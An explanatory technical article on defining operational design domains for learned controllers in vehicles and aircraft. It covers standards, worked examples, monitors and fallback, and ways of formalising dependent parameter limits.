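# Defining the Operating Scope of a Learned Controller

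## What an operating scope is

An operating scope is a written statement of the conditions in which people may rely on an automatic controller. For a driverless shuttle, it might be one fixed route, in daylight, below 25 mph. For a system that guides an aircraft down to a runway, it might be a list of airports, a range of approach angles and a minimum visibility. Engineers in driving and aviation usually call the scope an operational design domain, or ODD. Cranes had load limits long before computers, but defining a scope matters more when the controller has learned its behaviour from data.

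A learned controller is a component that uses a model fitted to examples to choose actions or to supply information used to choose them. A neural network that steers a car is a learned controller, and so is one that only finds pedestrians in a camera image while an ordinary program controls the braking.

### Why a learned controller needs a stated scope

Some controllers are written by hand, such as a cruise control that brakes when the gap to the car ahead drops below two seconds. An engineer can read that rule, look up the radar's range, and work out the speed above which the radar detects a stopped car too late. Aviation built its approval process on this kind of reading. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this process requirements-based "development assurance". Roughly, engineers write down what the system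 must do, break that into finer requirements, and check each piece of software against its own.

In supervised learning, the developer collects pairs of inputs and right answers, such as an image and the label "pedestrian". An algorithm compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to shrink the difference, and repeats this many times. The resulting model, which has a very large number of weights, reproduces the examples well and, if training goes well, also handles new inputs that resemble them. If the examples included no weather worse than light rain, no weight or line of code records that limit. The model also doesn't visibly stop working when an input falls outside what it learned. A steering model given a picture of a blizzard still returns a steering angle in the usual format.

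EASA accepts that its older methods need "significant adaptations or changes" for parts that learn, and proposes extending them with "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data and the learning process. It says the hard part is gaining enough confidence that a trained model will perform adequately on operational data that was not used in development. Nobody can show that a data set is complete without first deciding what it should cover, so EASA treats a correct and complete ODD as a precondition for good data sets.

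An operating scope is a decision that people make about a controller, and writing it down does not encode it in the controller's weights. The controller may be competent in only part of the scope or well beyond it. The reasons for the decision may not be technical. SAE International, the engineering body behind the main driving standard, notes that a manufacturer may restrict a scope because of revenue potential or its strategy for managing risk.

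### The operational design domain

That standard is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a system that drives anywhere a typically skilled person could). It defines an ODD as the "operating conditions" under which a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of its examples is a driverless truck that carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only in daytime.

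Under J3016, a feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables describe it, and the feature works as designed only when all of them are within their limits at once. The scope is also separate from the level of automation. Level 4 systems, which don't need a human to take over, have run for decades as airport shuttles because a closed track with physical barriers makes the job easy. A Level 3 system, which may ask a human to take over, is harder to build than these shuttles if it must cope with open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather.

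The first edition of J3016, from 2014, used "driving mode" for this idea. SAE International later advised against the phrase as imprecise because it leaves out many of the conditions that matter. In the US transport department's Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of September 2016, NHTSA, the department's road safety agency, defined the ODD as a description of the settings that a manufacturer has built its automated feature to handle. Its examples were road types, speed range, weather and daylight. In DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), the French transport ministry traces SAE's 2018 wording to that policy. NHTSA, for its part, took its levels of automation from SAE.

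The two wordings differ in one respect that is easy to miss. In the American policy the ODD is a description; in J3016 it is the conditions themselves. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, makes the distinction explicit and adds a third term:

- The *operational domain* is what the world presents: terrain, roads, weather, traffic.
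- The *operational design domain* is the part of it in which engineers designed a particular system to operate safely.
- The *ODD specification* is the finite list of statements that marks out that part, for instance "on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, up to 60 km/h".

Black ice is part of the operational domain regardless of which car drives over it, while the operational design domain (ODD) changes whenever engineers swap a sensor. Shakeri criticizes J3016 for leaving "operating condition" undefined and never relating the ODD to the wider world, which seems fair. The three terms at least help us describe what has gone wrong when a specification includes conditions the designers never considered.

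Aviation uses the same two terms differently. EASA's operational domain is itself a design choice, the conditions under which a whole AI-based system should function as intended. The ODD applies one or more layers down, to what EASA calls the AI/ML constituent (the bundle of hardware and software around the learned model), and it refines the conditions set for the system. For a landing aid, the operational domain might name airports and weather, while the vision component's ODD might specify the angle of the sun and the size of the runway in the image. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) describes the same allocation, with an ODD for each layer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses the terms the same way and notes that developers have had little guidance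 on how to apply them. A car engineer's ODD therefore often corresponds to an aviation engineer's operational domain, and a reader who moves between the two literatures has to check each time which system the scope belongs to. EASA also asks for more in the ODD than J3016 does: the range of each parameter, its distribution (how often each value occurs), and any dependence of one parameter's range on another.

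### A running example

Imagine a car whose learned controller drives on freeways and city streets. Five parameters, or measurable conditions, describe its situation at any moment.

| Parameter | Unit or categories | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Road type | map category | freeway or city street |
| Speed | km/h | at most 100 |
| Visibility | metres | at least 100 |
| Road wetness | dry, damp, wet, standing water | no standing water |
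| Camera health | usable share of the image, 0 to 1 | at least 0.9 |

The limits are invented and deliberately crude. Each moment of driving is a point with five coordinates, and the scope S is the set of points that meet all five limits. Driving on a dry freeway at 90 km/h with 400 metres of visibility and clean cameras is in S. If visibility drops to 60 metres, the car is outside S, no matter how far within their limits the other four values are.

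SAE International's list would not include camera health. J3016 treats a broken camera as a system failure, which is separate from leaving the ODD, and reserves "normal operation" for a vehicle that is inside its ODD and has no such failure. The example includes camera health because a learned model receives only pixels. A smeared lens and fog can produce much the same image, and may degrade the model's output in similar ways.

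### What a scope promises

A safety claim that rests on a scope is conditional. If the conditions lie in S, the controller fails less often than some rate r. With X standing for the current conditions:

failures per hour, given that X is in S, < r

The developer makes no claim about the controller's performance outside S. The controller may still work well there, but nobody has undertaken to show it. Public rules tend to express the developer's promise within S in words instead of numbers. UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, as DGITM quotes it, requires a system to be "free from unreasonable risks" within its declared boundaries. In a 2026 paper to a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA asks for evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain".

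The r a developer can reach depends on S. Guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems advises developers who cannot show enough safety within the defined conditions to consider restricting those conditions further. A developer can thus nearly always reach a given r by shrinking S, though the car will then drive less.

Suppose the car in the example is claimed to have fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours, where a failure is an action that would cause a crash unless someone or something else steps in. The claim can mean that the rate holds at every point of S, or only on average across the hours spent there. Suppose 99% of the hours in S are dry, with one failure per 100,000 hours, and 1% are wet, with one failure per 200 hours. The average is about one failure per 16,700 hours, so the car meets the claim on the second reading even though it fails 500 times as often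 in the wet as in the dry. The average also depends on how often it rains, which is a good reason for EASA to want distributions as well as ranges.

Suppose the car spends one hour in a thousand outside S without anyone noticing, and fails once every five hours there. That adds two failures per 10,000 hours of driving, twice what the promise allows inside S. The promise still holds, because it covers only driving inside S.

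### Leaving the scope

For this reason, the University of York guidance splits the claim into three parts: the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, it detects when those conditions no longer hold, and it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or on its own. The last two parts each have their own vocabulary.

A run-time monitor checks during operation whether the conditions for trust still hold. In the example, it would compare the five measured values with their limits. A different kind of monitor detects inputs that are *out of distribution*. EASA defines such data as coming from a different distribution than the training data, and reserves "outlier" for data outside the range of at least one ODD parameter. An input can be out of distribution without being an outlier, or an outlier without being out of distribution, because the operating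 scope and the training data need not cover the same range.

Fallback is the response when a vehicle has left its ODD or suffered a failure that prevents it from driving reliably. Under J3016, a Level 3 system asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds after asking, whereas a Level 4 system must manage the fallback itself. Brief changes in conditions do not always trigger fallback. SAE International gives the example of a highway feature that requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are faded for a short stretch, the feature keeps driving with the help of a digital map or the car ahead. It asks the driver to take over only if the lines stay obscured for longer. Because the system itself decides when a change requires fallback, the limits of its scope are less strict in practice than on paper.

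The minimal risk condition is the state a system tries to reach when it cannot or should not continue. In 2016, NHTSA defined it as a "low-risk operating condition", which could include a vehicle that was still moving. The 2021 edition of J3016 defines it as "a stable, stopped condition". The vehicle may stop on the shoulder, at a depot or in its current lane, depending on what has failed and where. The risk is minimal only relative to the available alternatives, so it can still be high, as when a car stops in a live freeway lane in fog.

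### Who writes a scope and who judges it

The developer writes the operating scope, or operational design domain (ODD). In 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to define and document an ODD for each automated system, develop their own tests for it, and summarise it in plain language in the owner's manual. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) has since published a common vocabulary so that developers can explain their ODDs to public agencies and the public. The developer may have to change the scope later, as the 2026 restrictions on freeway driving by the robotaxi company Waymo show.

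Who judges an operating scope depends on the industry. For road vehicles, J3016 imposes no requirements, and NHTSA's 2016 policy was guidance. But an aircraft maker must satisfy an authority before its aircraft can fly commercially. NHTSA, looking to the US aviation regulator for a model, reported that certification usually takes three to five years and that the Boeing 787 took eight. EASA's concept paper excludes learned components, for now, from the two most safety-critical assurance levels for airborne equipment. In late 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the European Union's AI Act.

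The document being judged may still be a poor one. *Navigating the landscape of operational design domains* (Hillen, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed standards, industry reports and research, and found that safety engineers were unsure how to write a high-quality ODD description even as laws and standards came to depend on it. It also concluded that a single description cannot serve every engineering use, because the requirements differ so much between uses.

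## Choosing the parameters and their ranges

To define an operating scope, engineers start with the intended use, which covers who will use the system, for what task, and where. They list the conditions that might matter there, keep those that affect performance or danger and that the system can measure on board, and set limits on them. They then translate the limits into conditions for the learned component and for the model inside it. They usually repeat these steps several times, because the model may not meet a limit that looked sensible for the whole car.

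*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* lays out an aviation version in five steps. Developers first write a concept of operations, which describes the users, their goals and how they will use the system. They tabulate the operational domain of the whole system, then split its job into functions to identify which ones the learned component will perform. Then they write that component's ODD and use it to choose the model's inputs. The concept of operations must include scenarios in which the system is already outside its designed conditions. That seems wise because it makes developers think about fallback before they set the limits.

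### Keeping and dropping conditions

Suppose a company builds the car from the running example for commuters in one northern city. A first list of parameters might contain rain, snow, fog, the height of the sun, road type, roadworks, tram tracks, cyclists, tyre wear, dirt on the lens and the colour of other vehicles.

A controller that learned from camera images might do badly on white trucks under a pale sky, so vehicle colour may need to be on its list of parameters. A radar with a hand-written braking rule wouldn't need colour on the list, since paint barely affects a radar echo. With a learned controller, engineers have to test a condition before they can safely drop it, so the list tends to be longer and less certain. Speed stays on the list even if the camera works equally well at 30 and 100 km/h, because a crash at 100 would do far more harm.

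Black ice affects braking more than almost anything else, but most cars can't measure it on the road ahead. Engineers can instead limit measurable conditions that tend to accompany it, for instance by ruling out damp roads below 3°C. This will keep the car parked on many mornings when there is no ice, but dropping ice from the parameters without a substitute would be worse, because the car would continue to drive over it.

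Some conditions have no obvious unit of measurement. EASA accepts that parameters such as weather or the time of year may need a "semantic approach", especially in computer vision, where the input is thousands of pixel values with no separate value for fog. People then have to agree on what counts as fog before they can label an image or set a limit.

### Starting lists

Few developers choose parameters from scratch. ISO 34503, the international standard that classifies ODD conditions for road vehicles, has three top-level groups: scenery (roads, junctions and structures), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle's own motion). Four of the example's five parameters fit into this classification, but camera health has no obvious place in it.

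Koopman and Fratrik's *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* has a wider scope. It lists factors to consider when validating an autonomous vehicle, grouped into four areas: the ODD, object and event detection and response, vehicle manoeuvres, and fault management. A smeared camera would presumably come under fault management.

For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* groups parameters by where they sit relative to the product:

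- *Environmental parameters* lie outside the aircraft. They include temperature, wind, ice and dust, along with brightness and contrast for optical sensors.
- *Operational parameters* lie within it, such as altitude, speed, and pitch and roll angles.
- *System health parameters* state whether the system must work only when nothing has failed, or also with a worn part, a dead sensor or a damaged control surface.

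Camera health clearly fits in the aviation grouping. But Koopman and Fratrik warn that any such list is unlikely to be complete, and offer theirs as protection against missing issues that are already known.

### Setting a range

Some limits come from a calculation. A car's stopping distance is

d = vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite and a the deceleration. At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s), with a delay of half a second and dry-road braking of 6 m/s², d is about 78 metres. The example's limits of 100 km/h and 100 metres of visibility therefore leave 22 metres to spare, provided the controller detects an obstacle as soon as it becomes visible.

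On a wet road, where the car brakes at 4 m/s², d rises to about 110 metres. The car can no longer stop in time, although speed, visibility and wetness are each within its limits. The engineers could lower the top speed to 94 km/h in all weather, or let the speed limit depend on the wetness.

Other limits come from test results. EASA suggests that developers could stop refining an ODD once the model or component meets certain performance requirements. But if engineers trim a range until the test results look good, they have fitted the limits to those tests and need new tests to support a claim about the trimmed range.

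### From the system to the model

A component's scope has to describe the data it receives. Take the part of the car that finds pedestrians. A person of height H at distance D appears in the image at a height of

h = fH / D

pixels, where f is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. If f is 2,000, a person 1.7 metres tall is 34 pixels high at 100 metres. The system-level limit of 100 metres thus becomes a requirement to detect people who are at least 34 pixels high.

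The component also needs parameters that would not normally be listed for the whole car. EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and blur from camera vibration, and microphone sensitivity for systems that use audio. It asks applicants to trace each component parameter to a system parameter where one exists. The 34 pixels trace back to visibility, but blur from vibration may have no corresponding parameter on the original list.

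The model's scope can be narrower than the system's when the model performs well enough in only part of the system's scope. Where the model's scope is narrower than the component's, the rest of the component has to keep the remaining inputs away from the model and handle them in some other way. In exceptional cases, EASA also allows the model's scope to be wider than the system's. For example, developers might train the pedestrian model on people as small as 25 pixels high, so that 34 pixels is not at the edge of the training data.

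### What EASA expects, and the status of its rules

Besides ranges, distributions and dependencies, EASA expects the component's requirements to cover monitoring the ODD, detecting out-of-distribution inputs and recording data. Experts in both the surrounding system and the learned component should then check that the parameters, ranges and dependencies are correct and complete.

Experts judge whether the list of parameters is complete, and EASA offers no calculation that would prove it. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that EASA's guidelines also require developers to demonstrate complete coverage of the ODD. Developers can only demonstrate coverage of the parameters on the list.

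These expectations are not yet binding rules. They come from Issue 02 of the concept paper, published in March 2024, which EASA describes as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The proposed Issue 03 is dated 3 June 2026, and EASA invited comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and "advanced automation", in which a human may be absent during the operation.

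EASA is developing the formal rules separately. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

Industry is writing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through joint work by SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. The working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents are due in mid-2027, so developers writing an aviation ODD are working from drafts for now.

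### A takeoff scope, point by point

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* gives an invented example with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (true airspeed divided by the speed of sound). In the example, a learned component helps during takeoff, and its stated scope is Mach 0 to 0.4 and an altitude of −1,300 to 15,000 feet.

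The altitude limits make sense because they cover the world's runways, from the lowest, by the Dead Sea at about −1,240 feet, to the highest civil one, in Sichuan at about 14,470 feet. But the developers have too little data on takeoffs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model to 0 feet and above and leave the component's scope unchanged.

The documented scope stops at Mach 0.4, but in service the component is used during takeoffs at up to Mach 0.5, because heavy aircraft such as freighters can exceed Mach 0.4 before the takeoff phase ends. If the developers never meant to include freighters, the operator is misusing the system. Otherwise, the developers missed a requirement, and the actual operating scope extends beyond the documented one.

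The same point can have a different status for the model and for the component:

| Mach number and altitude | For the model | For the component as specified |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at 0 ft | edge case | nominal |
| 0.4 at 0 ft | corner case | edge case |
| 0.4 at −1,300 ft | outlier | corner case |
| 0.45 at 5,000 ft | outlier | outlier |
| 0 at 15,000 ft | infeasible corner case | infeasible corner case |

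A *nominal* point lies in the interior of the scope. An *edge case* has exactly one parameter at its limit. A *corner case* has two or more parameters at their limits. (The paper's formal definition requires only "at least one", which would make every edge case a corner case too, but its examples all have two.) An *outlier* lies outside the scope.

An *infeasible corner case* combines parameter limits that are each acceptable but never occur together in the intended use. For example, an aircraft standing still at 15,000 feet would need a runway at that height, and none exists. The scope is therefore smaller than the rectangle formed by the speed and altitude ranges, and the infeasible corner counts as an outlier.

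The model must behave correctly at its edge cases and feasible corner cases, where training data is often thin. A takeoff at −1,300 feet, for example from a runway by the Dead Sea, is within the component's scope, but the model must never receive it. Tests of the model alone therefore can't show how the component handles such a takeoff.

An *inlier* is a wrong value that falls inside the scope. EASA gives the example of a temperature recorded in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. In the takeoff example, a scaling error changes a record at Mach 0.35 and 20,000 feet to one at 2,000 feet. The original would have been an obvious outlier, but the corrupted record looks like an ordinary takeoff, so the model returns a control value suited to the wrong altitude. A range check cannot catch this error, but comparing the altitude with an independent measurement might.

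### The parameter nobody listed

A *novelty* is a point that lies inside the scope only because the developers left out a parameter that would have excluded it. In the takeoff example, the missing parameter is air temperature. The developers assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the aircraft would fly at air temperatures similar to those at which they collected their data.

The speed of sound rises with temperature, so an aircraft at a given true airspeed has a lower Mach number in warm air. In the example, the model treats a takeoff at Mach 0.3 and 14,000 feet as if it were at Mach 0.225. The size of that shift is only illustrative, because air at that height would have to be about 200°C hotter than usual to produce it. Air that is 20°C warmer lowers Mach 0.3 to about 0.289. On a hot day, engines also give less thrust and the aircraft needs more runway.

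A monitor that receives only the listed parameters cannot detect novelty that lies only in a missing one. Suppose the listed parameters x are Mach number and altitude, and the missing parameter z is temperature. The monitor computes some function m(x), which has the same value for a cold takeoff (x, z₁) and a hot takeoff (x, z₂), so the monitor either accepts both or rejects both. Tighter limits or a more complex function would not distinguish them, because the monitor does not receive the temperature.

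A simple check against Mach 0.4 would flag the freighter at Mach 0.5. It would not flag a freighter at Mach 0.35, which is also a novelty if its weight changes what the controller should do and weight is not a listed parameter.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* makes the stronger claim that if developers could detect such data in operation, they would already have made the relevant feature a parameter. This is slightly overstated, because a camera image contains much more than the listed parameters, and a detector that works on the whole image might flag a snowdrift that nobody thought to list. A novelty may also be detectable if it pushes the model's output outside its permitted range. Neither method is certain to work, and a model that takes only two numbers as input has no equivalent of the whole-image detector.

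Developers therefore find most missing parameters by testing, reviewing the scope or studying operating records. They then add the parameter or change a range. Until they do, the promise made for the scope covers conditions that nobody has examined.

### A scope written into law

UN Regulation 157 shows how much of a real scope consists of numbers. It covers a Level 3 feature that drives within a lane on highways while the driver attends to something else. The original text of 2020 capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in effect meant traffic jams. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the cap to 130 km/h. The system may become active only if several conditions hold together:

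- *The road* bars pedestrians and cyclists and has a physical barrier between opposing directions of traffic. A car can check this against a map. But the rule concerns who may be on the road, and a stranded motorist may still walk there, so the regulation also requires the system to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view.
- *The driver* is in the seat with the belt fastened and is available to take over. Lists of road and weather conditions easily miss this one.
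- *The system* has no failure that affects safe operation, has passed its self-check and has a working data recorder. These are health parameters, in yes-or-no form.
- *The surroundings*, meaning environmental conditions and infrastructure, allow the system to operate. The condition sets no figure for rain, fog or light.

Only the speed cap is given as a number. The regulation leaves weather, which probably matters most to a camera-based model, to the manufacturer, who must declare the conditions for its own system. Two cars approved under the same regulation can therefore have quite different scopes, and a buyer can't tell from compliance alone whether a car will drive itself in heavy rain.

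### Scopes for general-purpose models

The idea has also spread to models that answer questions or write text on almost any subject. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined scope, such models have so many possible uses that their risks are "intractable" to evaluate. Aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle, and Khlaaf would likewise have developers assess a general model separately for each intended use. The proposed scope has five categories: the application, the people involved, the route by which harm could arise (such as training data or an interface), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Khlaaf expects users to add their own categories. The entries are labels, such as "Law" or "Human Health",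 without units or ranges. A car can compare its speed with 130 km/h, but someone has to judge whether a question about a sick relative's will belongs to law, health or both. The scope gives assessors a starting point, but a run-time monitor could not enforce it as it stands.

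## Describing parameters that depend on one another

The stopping-distance calculation showed that the car in the running example can meet every limit and still be unable to stop in time on a wet road. Speed, visibility and wetness are dependent parameters, which means that the acceptable or likely values of one vary with the values of another, and separate ranges cannot describe this dependence.

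### Why separate ranges fail

The stopping distance d = vt + v²/2a again serves as an example, with a delay t of 0.5 seconds and a road so wet that the car brakes at only 3 m/s². At 10 m/s (36 km/h), the car needs about 22 metres to stop, 5 during the delay and 17 while braking. Tripling the speed to 30 m/s (108 km/h) increases the distance more than sevenfold, to 165 metres, with 15 during the delay and 150 while braking.

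Engineers who want both 10 m/s and 30 m/s in the scope have to choose one minimum visibility for both speeds. If they choose 165 metres, the car is not allowed to drive at 10 m/s in fog with 60 metres of visibility, although that is nearly three times what it needs. If they choose 22 metres, the car is allowed to drive at 30 m/s with only 22 metres of visibility. It would then hit a stopped truck at about 105 km/h, because it covers 15 of the 22 metres before it starts braking.

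A single pair of fixed limits on speed and visibility is a poor compromise. A combination of speed and visibility is safe if the car can stop within the distance it sees. For speeds up to 100 km/h and visibility up to 200 metres, the pair of limits that admits the most safe combinations and no unsafe ones is a maximum speed of roughly 19 m/s (68 km/h) and a minimum visibility of roughly 70 metres. These limits cover 59% of the safe combinations, measured by area on a graph of speed against visibility, and keep the car off most freeways in the rain.

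### Physics, hazard and coincidence

Some combinations of parameter values are physically impossible. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give the example of a car's minimum turning radius, which depends on its speed. If the tyres can hold a sideways acceleration of at most 4 m/s², the tightest curve the car can follow at speed v has a radius of v²/4, which is 25 metres at 10 m/s and 225 metres at 30 m/s. The training data therefore doesn't need to include cars following a curve of 25-metre radius at 30 m/s, and a record of one probably comes from a faulty sensor.

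Other combinations occur easily and are dangerous. For example, a car can travel at 30 m/s in thick fog. Physics determines its stopping distance, but engineers decide that it must be able to stop within the distance it can see. They also have to identify the hazardous combinations in the first place. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) derives the attributes of a scope, and their limits, from an analysis of hazards, the causal chains behind them, and fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the events that could cause it. It helps engineers find hazardous combinations because it shows which events must occur together to cause the accident.

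Some conditions merely tend to occur together, as wet roads and poor visibility do. If the road is wet 20% of the time and visibility is below 100 metres 5% of the time, those figures alone allow the two to coincide anywhere from 0% to 5% of the time. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, notes that the usual formal vocabularies for scopes can express logical relations but not general tendencies such as "it is warmer in summer than in winter". Modellers usually capture such tendencies by filling in a table of conditional probabilities by hand, and changing one category can force changes throughout the table. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller instead states how often each value of a parameter occurs and writes a function for how one parameter shifts another. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, which testers can use to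 weight conditions by frequency.

When engineers set limits, they should distinguish between combinations of parameters that are physically impossible, hazardous, or only rare. They can safely leave out the impossible combinations, and they must exclude the hazardous ones. But a rare combination may be quite safe. Thick fog over a dry road is unusual in many places, yet a car stops sooner there than in thick fog over a wet road. A learned controller has probably seen few examples of a rare combination, which is a reason to test it more carefully but a weak reason to exclude the combination.

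A limit that relies on a tendency is also useful only while the tendency holds. The ban on driving on damp roads below 3°C was a proxy for avoiding black ice. In a city that salts its streets every night, it would mostly keep the car parked when the roads are safe.

### How much of a box is empty

A set of separate ranges forms a box: a rectangle for two parameters, and a shape with more dimensions for more. Suppose a fleet's records show a correlation of 0.9 between speed and visibility, because drivers speed up as the view clears. (A correlation of 1 would put every record on one rising straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relation.) On a graph the records form a narrow, slanted cloud, and if both parameters are roughly normally distributed, its natural outline is an ellipse. The ellipse fills this share of the smallest rectangle around it:

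(π/4) × √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation. With no correlation the share is 79%. At 0.9 it falls to 34%, so about two thirds of the rectangle lies outside the cloud. The empty part includes one corner with fast driving in fog and another with slow driving in clear air. The records are equally thin in both corners, and only one of them is dangerous.

Adding parameters makes the box emptier even if none of them are correlated. A circle that just fits inside a square fills 79% of it. A ball fills 52% of its cube in three dimensions, 16% in five and 0.25% in ten. This happens because a ten-dimensional cube has 1,024 corners, where all ten parameters are near a limit at once, and each corner is more than three times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is.

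If the records of a ten-parameter system filled a ball that just fit inside a box, more than 99% of the box would consist of combinations that nobody had recorded. Real records don't form such a regular shape, and an empty region isn't necessarily unsafe. However, a developer who claims that a controller is safe throughout a box is also claiming that it is safe in the corners.

### The example written four ways

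The table is a revised version of the wet-road part of the running example, where v is speed in m/s and s is visibility in metres. Road type and camera health still have separate limits, but the flat 100-metre minimum for visibility no longer applies. The last column repeats the earlier comparison, for speeds up to 100 km/h and visibility up to 200 metres.

| Description | Limits on a wet road | Share of safe combinations included |
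|---|---|---|
| Box | v ≤ 19 and s ≥ 70 | 59% |
| Linear constraints | v ≤ 27.8, s ≥ 3v and s ≥ 8v − 75 | 96% |
| Conditional rules | at most 100 km/h if s ≥ 150, 80 if s ≥ 100, 55 if s ≥ 50, 35 if s ≥ 25; otherwise out of scope | 84% |
| Region fitted to data | a score computed from past records is above a threshold | depends on the records |

The box is the easiest to read, check and explain to a passenger. In Shakeri's formal notation, each statement compares one attribute with one fixed value, so a scope made only of such statements is always a box. Christensen and colleagues object that this kind of notation cannot handle constraints on combinations of parameters. They are right about the statements as Shakeri defines them, although Shakeri deliberately kept the example simple.

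### Linear constraints

A linear constraint can involve several parameters, as long as it only multiplies them by constants and adds the results. The combinations that satisfy a set of such constraints form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In matrix form, the polytope is the set of points x for which Ax ≤ b, where each row of A and the matching entry of b describe one side.

The true limit in the example is a curve, s = 0.5v + v²/6, so the engineers have to approximate it with straight lines. The two lines in the table join points on the curve at 0, 15 and 30 m/s. Because the curve bends upwards, each line lies above it between the points it joins, which is the safe side. The lines require at most 9.4 metres more visibility than the car needs, and using twice as many lines would reduce the maximum excess to about 2.3 metres. Fitting the lines by least squares would put parts of them below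 the curve, and the scope would then include speeds at which the car can't stop in time.

A single polytope of this kind is convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. This is a problem when an unsafe region lies between two safe ones. Christensen and colleagues note that developers can avoid this problem by joining several convex polytopes into one scope. The example needs at least one polytope for dry roads and another for wet ones, because wetness is a category and doesn't fit naturally into a sum.

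The method still needs somebody who knows roughly where the boundary is. Anyone can look up a car's stopping distance, but no textbook formula describes how rain, low sun and a slightly dirty lens jointly affect a neural network that detects pedestrians.

### Conditional rules

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), known as ISO 34503, requires developers to use a prescribed format to define how attributes depend on one another. In its example, a system may drive at up to 70 km/h without rain and up to 40 km/h in rain. A rule like this replaces one box with two smaller ones, and the four wet-road rules in the table form a staircase of boxes on the safe side of the curve.

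The standard also allows limits on duration, such as no more than two minutes of heavy rain. It treats a general term as covering every condition in that category, so a developer who lists "rainfall" as permitted has permitted rain of any intensity. If the system can only handle light rain (below 2.5 mm per hour), the developer has to state that limit.

ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, publishes OpenODD, a machine-readable format for scopes (ASAM, 2025). It released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025. Developers build a scope from modular rules that include or exclude conditions. They can write it in YAML (a plain-text format), in a spreadsheet or in the language ASAM uses for test scenarios, and convert it from one to another.

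In an earlier concept paper, ASAM made support for conditional statements a requirement and sketched a possible syntax. The keyword DETERMINE defines a term: heavy rain, for instance, is more than 5 mm per hour with droplets over 1 mm across. SUITABLE and UNSUITABLE, followed by WHEN, admit or exclude something under a condition. One of the rules for the example might look like this:

`UNSUITABLE driving WHEN (road = wet) AND (visibility < 150 m) AND (speed > 80 km/h)`

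The concept paper also calls for mathematical functions inside conditions. With those, the engineers could replace the staircase with a single rule, s ≥ 0.5v + v²/6, which allows exactly the safe combinations in the comparison. Under the staircase, the top speed jumps between 80 and 55 km/h when visibility hovers around 100 metres, so the car needs a margin or a delay to keep it from braking every few seconds. The single rule would avoid these jumps.

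Without functions, the number of rules can grow quickly. Five parameters with four bands each have 1,024 combinations. Nobody will write a rule for each, so the outcome depends on how the format treats whatever the rules don't mention. The concept paper offers a permissive default, which includes everything unless a rule excludes it, and a restrictive default, which excludes everything unless a rule includes it. The restrictive default is safer when the developers forget to assess a listed attribute, such as snow. It gives no protection when they forget to assess a combination, such as wet roads, high speed and moderate fog, because they have already admitted each condition separately.

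Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, likewise count conditional statements among the criteria for a good formal scope. Pkl is a configuration language from Apple that rejects values outside a declared range. Their example of a dependency is that lanes must be wider than 2.6 metres if the scope includes trucks. However, their line of code for lane width only sets a fixed range of 2.7 to 3.2 metres. This range meets the requirement for trucks, but it also excludes narrower lanes on roads without them.

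### Checking rules by machine

People who write dozens of rules will eventually write two that conflict. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates scopes from YAML into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make all the formulas true.

One worked example is a parking assistant that supports spaces longer than 12 metres on a curve. It excludes spaces that are both covered by a puddle or snow and located on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's own lane. A snow-covered space elsewhere is acceptable, and so is a shoulder without snow or puddles. The rule excludes only the combination, which a list of separate ranges could not express. When the tool receives a snow-covered, 13-metre space on the shoulder of a curve, the solver finds that these facts contradict the rules, so the situation is outside the scope.

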